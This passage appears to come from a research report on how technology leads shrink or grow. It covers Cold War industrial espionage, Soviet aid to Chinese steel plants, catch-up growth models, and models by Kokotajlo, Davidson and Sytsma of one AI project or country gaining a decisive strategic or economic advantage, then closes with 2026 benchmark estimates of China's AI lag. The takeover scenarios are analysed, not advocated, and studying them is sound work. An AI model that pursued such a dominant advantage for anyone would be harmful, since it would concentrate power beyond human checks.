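In their published paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the working paper, that ratio was about 35 percent in 1989, so without the spying it would have been about 30 percent. Two decades of spying therefore narrowed the gap by about 5 percentage points and left East Germany 65 points behind. The gain still equaled roughly nine years of growth at the pace East German industry was achieving.

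The Stasi spied most on computers and electronics, but East Germany still fell further behind in that sector. West German productivity there was 4.8 times East German productivity in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in 2017 that the 1989 ratio would have been 6.6 without spying. The main benefit of the spying was therefore to slow East Germany's relative decline.

East Germany turned to spies for help in making a one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics company, ordered documents and samples of such a chip from the Stasi. Spies delivered manufacturing information and a sample in 1988, and that September the company presented its own first chips to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Japanese companies were already mass-producing them, which East Germany never did. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the career of Gerhardt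 Ronneberger, one of the country's most capable spies, to question the Stasi's economic value. He obtained embargoed Toshiba and Intel chips, but they did little to close the technological gap.

### Did stealing replace research?

East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. According to the working paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of stolen information reduced patent applications by about half the East German average. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, since an engineer who improves a stolen design may prefer not to publish it. But the result fits the historian Kristie Macrakis's account of a country that put more and more resources into stealing technology while its own research suffered.

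The lost research offset only part of the gain from spying. Glitz and Meyersson simulated East German productivity without spying, first with the actual level of patenting and then with the higher level they would have expected without it. The estimated gain from spying was about a quarter smaller in the second simulation. This estimate could miss slower damage, such as a generation of engineers with little experience of designing anything new. Meyersson told the journal *Science*, in remarks reprinted by OODA Loop, that espionage was "a way to keep up", not a way to become a world leader.

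The estimated financial return on the spying is very large, but it leaves out major costs. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The foreign intelligence service reported an operating budget of only about 31 million East and West German marks combined, but that excludes the engineers and factories needed to turn stolen documents into products. The Stasi's own estimate of the benefits was far lower, at a little over 1.5 billion East German marks a year in the late 1980s.

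Theft may also reduce research in the country that loses its secrets. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) studied 164 publicly disclosed incidents of spying against American companies since the 1990s. China benefited from 80 percent of them. Sales and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years at companies whose secrets spies had obtained, but not at companies where the attempt had failed. In one failed attempt, police arrested an employee of the paint maker Valspar before he could deliver the files he had copied. Failed attempts make a good comparison because spies presumably thought those companies' secrets were valuable too.

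American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60 percent over a decade, but Chinese exports in the same industries did not rise overall, so it is hard to blame the whole American loss on Chinese competitors using stolen technology. Some of these industries may have been declining for other reasons, and companies may be more likely to report a theft that has hurt them badly. Glitz and Meyersson found no damage to West German productivity, perhaps because East and West German companies rarely competed for the same customers. If both results are right, a follower that sells in the leader's markets can shorten a lead both by learning from what it steals and by taking sales that pay for the leader's research.

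### Soviet acquisition of Western technology

The Soviet Union ran a larger programme, but the evidence on its effects is weaker. The US government published figures on it in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985). The document does not name the agency that wrote it. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted when he sent out a copy that its style might look familiar, so the CIA probably wrote it.

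The Soviet Military Industrial Commission (VPK) collected requests for Western equipment and documents from 12 weapons-related industries. It passed them to the intelligence services, trade officials and visiting scientists. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year and satisfied about a third. It set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases. Requests could be as specific as technical documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer, dated no earlier than 1974.

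Each year the programme brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents. Soviet military researchers used about half of the hardware but only a fifth of the documents. Copying the design of one American memory-chip tester saved several hundred person-years of work. A separate programme used false buyers and other illegal trade to obtain factory equipment, including more than 2,500 machines for making microelectronics.

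American officials said that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology. We can't tell from that number how much time the projects saved, because there is no comparison with similar projects that received nothing. The estimates of savings came from the Soviet ministries that had requested the material and had reason to justify their requests. The US government was arguing for stricter export controls and counterintelligence.

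The same officials believed that the Soviet Union had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics, but expected it to depend on Western innovation into the 1990s, largely for the domestic reasons that held back its computing. The CIA had noted in 1983 that using Western technology saved money and freed Soviet resources for other work. But CIA analysts still put the Soviet Union more than a decade behind in mainframe computers. The VPK, like the Stasi, helped its country keep up in some fields but not catch up in computing, which was changing fastest.

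### Soviet machines and training in Chinese steel plants

The best evidence on whether machines or know-how matter more comes from a transfer that the leading power made willingly and then stopped. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build the 156 Projects, a set of industrial complexes worth about 45 percent of China's total output in 1949. They included 304 steel plants, each meant to copy a Soviet one. Soviet factories would send the latest machinery, and Soviet experts would spend about three years training Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians.

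Fires, floods, railway accidents and a shortage of translators delayed much of this help. The plants opened with older Chinese equipment while they waited. In July 1960, as relations between the two governments collapsed, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 of the steel plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows all three groups over four decades.

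Three plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, show how chance separated the groups. Planners had intended all three to have the same type of blast furnace, but a fire destroyed Taiyuan's before the Soviets could ship it. The Soviet experts reached Baotou in 1958 and trained its workers, but had to go home before visiting Tangshan. A foreign visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw modern equipment but enormous amounts of scrap, because workers were copying Soviet designs without understanding them. Taiyuan still had its old equipment.

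The table gives Giorcelli and Li's estimates of the effects on steel output for all 304 plants.

| Time after the transfer | Machines only, compared with no transfer | Machines and training, compared with machines only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | No significant difference | 8% higher |
| 7 years | 12% higher | Not listed separately |
| 20 years | Advantage fading to insignificance | 19% higher |
| 40 years | No significant difference | 49% higher |

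The machines alone gave plants an advantage that faded as the equipment became obsolete. Trained engineers could develop new processes and replace the Soviet machines with better ones, even in the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little access to foreign technology. After China opened to trade in 1978, plants with trained engineers relied less on Western equipment and exported more high-quality steel. Their suppliers and customers also benefited, but those of plants that had received only machines did not.

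Before the transfers, the three groups of plants had similar output, productivity, workforces and access to coal, and were growing at similar rates. This supports the view that delays, not official favouritism, determined which transfers each plant received. Giorcelli and Li also found no sign that the government later gave the trained plants more inputs or loans. Their data come from internal reports in a planned economy, where managers sometimes had reason to exaggerate, although customers could check how much steel they had received.

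The study has no group that received training without machines, so it cannot show how well training would have worked on its own. It also compares Chinese plants only with one another, so a plant with a 49 percent advantage over a poor Chinese plant may still have been behind the best in Japan. When the Soviet experts left in 1960, they took their documents with them but could not take back the training, and the engineers they had trained kept improving their plants for decades.

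### Documents, machines and trained people

The Chinese results suggest that most of the lasting value of the Soviet aid came from trained people. Slater's success with machines that his employers could not get to work, Jackson's steel, and Klimov's long visit to Britain when the Soviet Union was buying the Nene also suggest that skilled people matter most. Yet Parliament abandoned its controls on workers nineteen years before its last controls on machines, because governments can search for machines more easily than they can check what a worker knows.

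The Japanese study gives written knowledge a central role, which seems to contradict this, but the documents were used differently. Japan published its manuals so that thousands of students, mechanics and factory owners could learn from them, while the Stasi and the VPK sent secret papers to a few chosen institutes and factories. Macrakis argues that this secrecy conflicted with the openness that good research needs. Documents may be most valuable when they help train many people, or when a few experts already know enough to use them, as Soviet physicists did with the atomic reports.

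In East Germany, a small share of the stolen material probably provided most of the benefit. The Stasi rated fewer than 3 percent of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and Glitz and Meyersson found by far the largest effect for these. They found no significant effect for the next two grades, which covered about 90 percent of assessed items. Yet low-rated items seemed to help a little, so either the Stasi's ratings or the statistical estimates are unreliable for these items.

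None of these studies shows theft closing a large gap by itself. But most of the followers they examine were far behind, and a close rival might gain more. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the initial productivity gap. A given flow of stolen information had about six times as much effect in the group closest to West Germany as in the third closest, and no significant effect in the furthest. Glitz and Meyersson attribute the difference to absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside knowledge. The exact ratio is doubtful, because the closest group probably included oil refining and utilities, where East German productivity sometimes appears to have matched or exceeded West Germany's. But if the pattern is right, a leader has most to lose from spying when its rival is only slightly behind.

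## Mathematical models of when a lead shrinks, holds or grows

Stolen information helped East German industries most when they were already close behind West Germany's. The best-known economic model of catch-up assumes instead that followers gain fastest when they are far behind, because they have more to copy. Equations can show how long a lead would last under each assumption and which unknown quantity matters most, but not which assumption is right.

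### A follower that closes part of the gap each year

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) sets out to explain why education matters for growth. American farmers with more schooling had adopted new methods sooner because they could judge from farm journals which ones were promising, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until their neighbours had succeeded with them. Nelson and Phelps therefore made the speed of adoption in their model depend on education.

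Their model compares T, the best technology available, with A, the technology in use. Economists later applied it to countries, with T as the leader's level and A as the follower's:

follower's growth rate = φ × (T/A − 1)

Each year the follower closes a fraction φ of the distance to the leader. If φ is 0.05 and the leader is twice as advanced, the follower grows at 5 percent a year.

Suppose the leader grows at a steady rate g. A follower growing faster than g narrows the gap, which leaves it less to copy and slows it down. A follower growing more slowly falls further behind, which leaves it more to copy and speeds it up. The gap therefore settles where both grow at g. Setting the follower's growth rate equal to g and rearranging gives

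T/A = 1 + g/φ

The earlier conversion from ratios to years then gives the lead time:

lead time = ln(1 + g/φ) / g

The table applies these formulas to frontiers that grow at 2 percent and 20 percent a year.

| Frontier growth (g) | Catch-up rate (φ) | Level gap | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.4-fold | 17 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 5-fold | 8 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.4-fold | 1.7 |

If research speeds up tenfold and copying does not, the gap in technology level grows much larger, but the leader's lead in years halves. If copying also speeds up tenfold, the level gap stays at 1.4-fold and the lead in years falls to a tenth of what it was. People who expect AI-automated research to produce a lasting advantage and people who expect rivals to keep up therefore disagree largely about whether the speed of copying (φ) would rise along with the speed of research (g).

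The larger gap would take time to open. If frontier growth jumped from 2 to 20 percent while φ stayed at 0.05, the gap would rise from 1.4-fold to about 2.9-fold after five years and 4.1-fold after ten. A follower would have some years to raise its catch-up rate, for example by training more engineers.

Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model, in which the follower adopts every technique after a fixed delay. With a 17-year delay and 20 percent growth, the level gap would be about 30-fold, instead of 5-fold as in the main model. The gap is smaller in the main model because the follower grows faster when the gap is larger. They found the simpler model unsatisfactory because a business in it adopts a very profitable technique no sooner than a barely useful one.

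In at least one historical case, the frontier sped up more than catch-up did. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. If both ratios were steady gaps in the model, g/φ would have risen sixfold, from 4 to 24. This is only an illustration, because Mali's poverty has many causes besides slow copying.

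### When the follower is too far behind to copy

In the main model, even a follower with a very low φ eventually grows as fast as the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, tested an alternative in which distance makes copying harder:

follower's growth rate = own innovation + φ × (1 − A/T)

The bracket can never exceed 1, so the follower can't grow faster than its own innovation plus φ. If the leader grows faster than that, the gap widens without limit. For a follower with no innovation of its own and φ = 0.05, the gap settles at about 1.7-fold when the frontier grows at 2 percent a year, close to the first model's result. When the frontier grows at 20 percent, the follower grows at most 5 percent, at least 15 percentage points slower than the leader. The two equations are therefore hard to tell apart at ordinary growth rates, but after a large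 acceleration they disagree about whether the gap settles or keeps widening.

In data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, Benhabib and Spiegel found more support for the second equation. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than America's. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They estimated the threshold from the same growth figures, so this is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below it.

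Every great power today is far above that level of schooling. But a rival may lack something else it needs for copying, as the Soviet Union did when it could not reproduce dense chips. The second equation also implies that a country can fall below the threshold because the frontier starts moving faster, even if the country gets no worse at anything.

### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked how long a lead would have to be for the leader to take over the world. He started from Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30 percent or more, although many people thought that gradual change ruled it out because many projects would advance together.

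He began with a comparison across time. Chess players use Elo ratings to measure strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. If progress becomes s times faster, he reasoned, the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion:

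lead needed = 30 years / s

A lead of 3 years would be enough at 10 times the old speed, and a lead of 0.3 years would be enough at 100 times. He thought leads of that length were common among technology projects.

His best-known example is Germany in 1939, which he thought could have defeated the whole world of 1910. But its tanks and aircraft would have needed fuel, steel and ammunition that the industry of 1910 could hardly have supplied. The 30-year figure also comes from comparing large states. A company that spends a hundred-thousandth of world output would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world, so it would probably need a much longer lead than Germany's.

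Kokotajlo next modelled how a project might gain such a lead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes them for every project to use or hoards them for itself. The project with the most hoarded ideas therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover many more. If having more ideas also speeds up research, its advantage in ideas grows. Kokotajlo used this model to answer the objection that a leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

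Ideas can escape through leaks, spies and products that rivals take apart. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times more common, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. He also thought a project could go about five years without having to sell its technology if investors or a parent company supported it, as DeepMind's parent company had supported DeepMind. In his scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months but still equals 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, although his own assumptions imply only 5 to 50 years.

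### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew the claim that the leader's lead in time would tend to grow, because he had confused it with a lead in ideas. The two are related by

lead time = ideas the follower lacks / ideas the follower gains per year

If the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, the lead is three years. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

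If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time, as with Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway ramp. But he thought it more realistic that most of the leader's new ideas would come from public research. If 90 percent of them did, the effect would be like a strong wind behind both cars, providing 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars would grow slightly, but the time between them would shrink a great deal.

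Suppose the leader starts 300 ideas ahead and gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 its own, while the rival gains the same 900 and finds 90 itself. The lead grows by only 10 ideas a year. After five years it is 350 ideas, which is still about four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

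The correction removes most of the benefit Kokotajlo had expected from faster progress. Before the acceleration, a project with a three-year lead has a tenth of the 30 years he thought necessary. After a tenfold acceleration it needs only three years, but if its stock of hoarded ideas hasn't grown, its lead has shrunk to 0.3 years, still a tenth of what it needs. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible, and that one company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research when the acceleration began would probably be enough.

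### Christiano's objections

Christiano objected to the model on economic grounds. A company lets others use its technology because they pay for it, and it can spend the money on more research. A project that keeps its technology to itself gives up that income. Investors could support unprofitable AI projects while AI was worth little, but once the technology became very valuable, projects that sold it would grow much faster than those that did not.

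Kokotajlo partly agreed. In a rapidly growing economy, even a rich sponsor might soon be poor compared with companies that had been selling AI all along, so a hoarding project's lead would shrink with its share of funding. He suggested a government could avoid this by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project. A company might also sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google earns money from search while keeping its algorithms secret. That would protect its income, though customers might still learn something from the AI's answers.

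Christiano also disputed how much secret insights would matter compared with computers, energy and data. If computing power determines progress, a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of world spending and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo replied that the leader needed only to have more computing power than any single rival. His reply holds unless the rivals pool their resources.

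Kokotajlo had considered such a coalition, in which rivals would share discoveries with one another but not with the leader. In his model, the leader would then lose the public ideas that help it. He expected this to be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because he thought AI progress depended more on a few talented people talking face to face. He also pointed out that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, and might itself gain a decisive advantage.

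### Davidson's model of accelerating economies

Davidson applies a similar model to whole countries in his essay for Forethought. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same ratio, but Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output and still more workers. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

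In the simplest case, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth rate = k × Y. Its output after t years is then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The table follows two countries with starting outputs of 2 and 1 and k = 0.01.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate (% a year) |
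|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10 |
| 49.5 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 | 200 |

The leader makes 99 percent of the two countries' output by the middle of the last year. The formula gives it infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only part of the path. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years for one country to dominate in this way. He finds it plausible that labour and machines could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

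The follower is always 50 years behind the leader. The leader starts with an output of 2, which the follower reaches in year 50, and reaches 4 in year 25, which the follower reaches in year 75. But the leader's output grows far more in its last few years than in all the years before, so the ratio of its output to the follower's grows without limit.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade share one another's inputs and inventions. Growth then depends on the size of the trading bloc, not the size of the country. The United States makes about 25 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so if the other countries trade freely with one another, their bloc is three times as large and grows faster than the United States. This is why Davidson sets the threshold at more than half of world output.

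He thinks an AI leader could plausibly pass that threshold, and that the United States and its allies together already have. How much the United States alone would have to grow depends on the exchange rate used. To reach half, it would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's if it starts from 25 percent, or increase it nearly sixfold if it starts from its 15 percent share at purchasing power parity.

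No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate much of ASML's expertise before it could make advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. That would leave each country's share of world output unchanged, and in an economy that doubled every few weeks, the loss might not last long. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

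The assumption of equal losses matters. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output, and a break cuts its production by two-thirds but everyone else's by half. The leader would fall from 60 units to 20 and the others from 40 to 20, so the leader would no longer have a majority. A leader that specialises in AI and buys its machines abroad might well lose more than its customers.

### What copying does to the growing gap

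Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that rivals can copy the leader. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of performance against computing time, which he thinks made similar models much easier to build. A rival can also train its own AI on the answers of a leader's AI that is available online, or buy a leader's robot and take it apart.

He also expects production to spread for ordinary commercial reasons. If the United States leads in AI, it will have plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers will be elsewhere. American AI companies could earn a great deal by telling workers in existing German factories how to make better robots, which would then make more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by companies competing fiercely with one another, and Chinese companies might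 take the business instead.

Adding Nelson and Phelps's catch-up term to Davidson's equation shows how much copying would have to occur. The follower's growth rate becomes kF + φ(L/F − 1), where L and F are the outputs of leader and follower. Subtracting this from the leader's growth rate, kL, gives

growth rate of the ratio L/F = (kF − φ) × (L/F − 1)

The gap therefore shrinks as long as the follower's growth rate from its own resources, kF, is below its catch-up rate, φ. With the earlier starting sizes and φ = 0.05, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3 by year 25 and is still about 1.3 in year 40. Without copying, it would have been 6 in year 40. But by then the follower's own growth has passed 5 percent, and the gap widens again. In this model, a fixed rate of copying only delays the leader from pulling away, and preventing it requires copying to speed up as growth does.

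Davidson is unsure how strong copying would be after such a change. He thinks a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. A group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, or an alliance of democracies might extend its controls on AI chips. A company could coordinate more easily than a country but would start much smaller. If it acquired $1 trillion of machines and doubled them every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. When he made this calculation, Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work, though he later thought faster growth more plausible.

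Members of an alliance might also fear that their own allies would later leave them behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could overcome this fear, and that a single government could prevent its own regions from splitting off.

Even a leader with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, after which the others could catch up. Davidson therefore considers what would happen if the leader claimed resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries took shares of the rest in proportion to their output, a temporary lead in technology would become a permanent lead in resources. This would happen only if other countries allowed it, and Forethought's essay deliberately leaves out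 military responses.

### Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage

Instead of total output, Sytsma's RAND model follows his three gaps between a leading and a following bloc: AI quality (x), use (z) and hardware (h). A fourth gap, y, measures income. All four are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Leaving out the temporary head start, the equations are

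yearly change in x = λₓx + βz

yearly change in z = ρx + λ_z z − a penalty when z is greater than h

yearly change in h = μy + λₕh

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as followers copy and invest. For example, if λₓ is −0.14, the quality gap halves in five years. A positive λₓ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, as in an intelligence explosion. The other coefficients measure how the gaps affect each other. Wider use provides experience that improves AI (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for hardware (μ). When hardware is scarce, the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run, so h replaces z in the first equation.

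A decisive economic advantage exists when these connections overpower the forces that close the gaps. This can happen even if λₓ is negative. With plenty of hardware, the gaps grow if

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

If both λs are −0.2, the right side is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81, so a small lead grows. When both are 0.1, the left side is 0.01, so the lead fades. Sytsma calls this loop between use and quality a development flywheel.

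When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead turn its income into hardware that the follower can't afford. If investment responds quickly to profits, the condition becomes

β × μ > λₓ × (λₕ + μ)

With β at 0.9 and the two λs at −0.2, the gap grows once μ exceeds about 0.036. Sytsma treats μ as roughly the share of output a bloc spends each year on AI infrastructure, so the threshold is about 3.6 percent of output. He considers values from 0.3 percent, based on recent spending on cloud computing, to 10 percent, which he compares to mobilising for war. A shortage of chips can therefore widen a lead as well as limit it, if the richer side can use its wealth to overcome the shortage faster.

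### The 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. He counted how often the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. If the two start out equally rich, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

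This happened in 2,024 runs, or 51 percent. The share was 39 percent with the shortest head start and slow capital, and 62 percent with the longest head start and fast capital. In about a fifth of all runs, the gap closed. In the rest, it was growing but had not become extreme, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. By his definition, these gaps also count as decisive economic advantages.

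Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme cases. Of the rest, the hardware loop produced 80 and the flywheel without scarce hardware produced 2. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, though the fastest cases took about three years.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

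The share of simulations that reach a given outcome depends on which parameter values the modeller tries and how often. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of his runs assumed from the start that AI progress reinforces itself. Nobody has measured how likely that is. He chose the range to explore many possible futures and says the results are not forecasts.

The published totals allow a rough recalculation. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λₓ, and 78 percent of those produced a hundredfold gap. About 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so did. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 10 percent chance would therefore get an overall figure of about 13 percent instead of 51 percent. With a 90 percent chance, the figure would be about 70 percent. These figures still depend on his other choices, such as drawing β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1 because there was no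 evidence about either.

The upper limit for λₓ also rests on several guesses. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, equivalent to doubling every six months. He assumed that automated research would quadruple this rate, that half of the improvement would matter for overall technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying:

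0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

If only a tenth of the extra speed survived, the limit would be about 0.2.

A deeper problem is that he used this number for λₓ, which measures something else. The calculation gives the difference between two growth rates, which would add a constant 0.5 to the logarithmic gap each year. In the model, λₓ multiplies the gap, so the logarithmic gap grows exponentially. Starting from a 10 percent lead in quality, adding 0.5 a year makes the leader about 160 times better than its rival after ten years, while a λₓ of 0.5 makes it more than a million times better. Some of the fastest divergence in the simulations may therefore come from a much stronger assumption than the estimate supports.

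Other simplifications could move the results in either direction. In the model, the two blocs do not trade goods, third countries cannot form alliances, and AI always does what its operators intend. AI is also a perfect substitute for human workers, although Sytsma shows that the gaps can still grow without this assumption. The parameters stay constant throughout each run, but he notes that if copying became stronger as the gap grew, the gap would end up very large but finite instead of growing forever. That would bring his model closer to Nelson and Phelps's, in which a follower with more to copy grows faster.

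### Early and late responses

Sytsma then repeated the runs that had produced a hundredfold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" hinders the leader's AI research and its access to hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the full 20 years.

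| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress (% avoided) | Without it (% avoided) |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3 | 30 |
| Denial, medium | 6 | 68 |
| Denial, strong | 12 | 93 |
| Containment, weak | 0.3 | 10 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19 |

Responding earlier helped. With self-reinforcing progress, strong denial prevented about 25 percent of the extreme gaps if it began early, roughly twice as many as if it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that an early, weak response generally works better than a late, strong one. His results support this less clearly when progress was not self-reinforcing. In those cases, strong denial worked almost equally well from several early starting points, and when it began at a fivefold gap, it prevented three times as many extreme gaps as weak denial did.

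Denial does poorly against self-reinforcing progress largely because of how he defined the policy. Strong denial lowers λₓ by 0.06, but the positive values in his simulations run up to 0.50, so nearly nine-tenths of them stay positive and the gap keeps reinforcing itself. A policy that cut the leader's supply of advanced chips enough to lower λₓ by 0.3 would have done much better. How far a real government could lower λₓ depends on how heavily automated research relies on hardware that a rival can withhold, and the model takes that reliance as given.

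## Measurements of the lead in AI today

Sytsma had to guess how quickly a gap in AI quality closes by itself, but researchers can measure its current size. By most estimates, the best Chinese models of 2026 matched what the best American models could do four to ten months earlier. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them, while leading American developers keep their models closed. Comparing open models with closed ones therefore gives roughly the same result as comparing Chinese models with American ones.

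### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures China's lag on a given day by taking the score of the best Chinese model then available and counting the time since the best American model was last at or below that score.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. An American model had first passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was five months. The lag then grew by a day for each day that passed without a better Chinese model.

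scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the measured lag depends on which earlier model one picks, because companies release models in steps. The best American model scoring just below Kimi K2.6 was OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, which would make the lag more than eight months. Dividing the gap in scores by the speed of progress gives a lag of just over five months. The top American score was 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6's when that model came out, and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

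Scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, but it counted an open model as having caught up if there was at least a 5 percent chance that it was the better one. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure is probably closer to what people mean by a lag.

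All these figures are backward-looking, like the income lags of Comin and colleagues, so they do not show how long Chinese developers will need to match the newest American model.

### How the lag changes with the test

Estimates of how far behind a model is can differ by months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with an American model only 2.2 months older.

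GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows where such differences come from. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it reached the top of a global coding ranking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The table compares some of GLM-5.2's scores with those of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring.

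| Test | Are the tasks public? | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Attacking a browser component (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 57.2 |

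The gap almost disappears in mathematics and science because both models answer nearly every question correctly. It is much wider on harder tasks. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers could not prepare their models for it.

*How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests more systematically. For each of 17 tests, it marks a series of score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to reach each level and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public tests because developers of open models tune them to those tests, or fail to remove the test questions from the training data.

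Testing errors may explain part of the difference. People who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and some hosts run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics test, which may have raised its scores. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results, and still found a large gap on PortBench.

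### Gaps given as percentages

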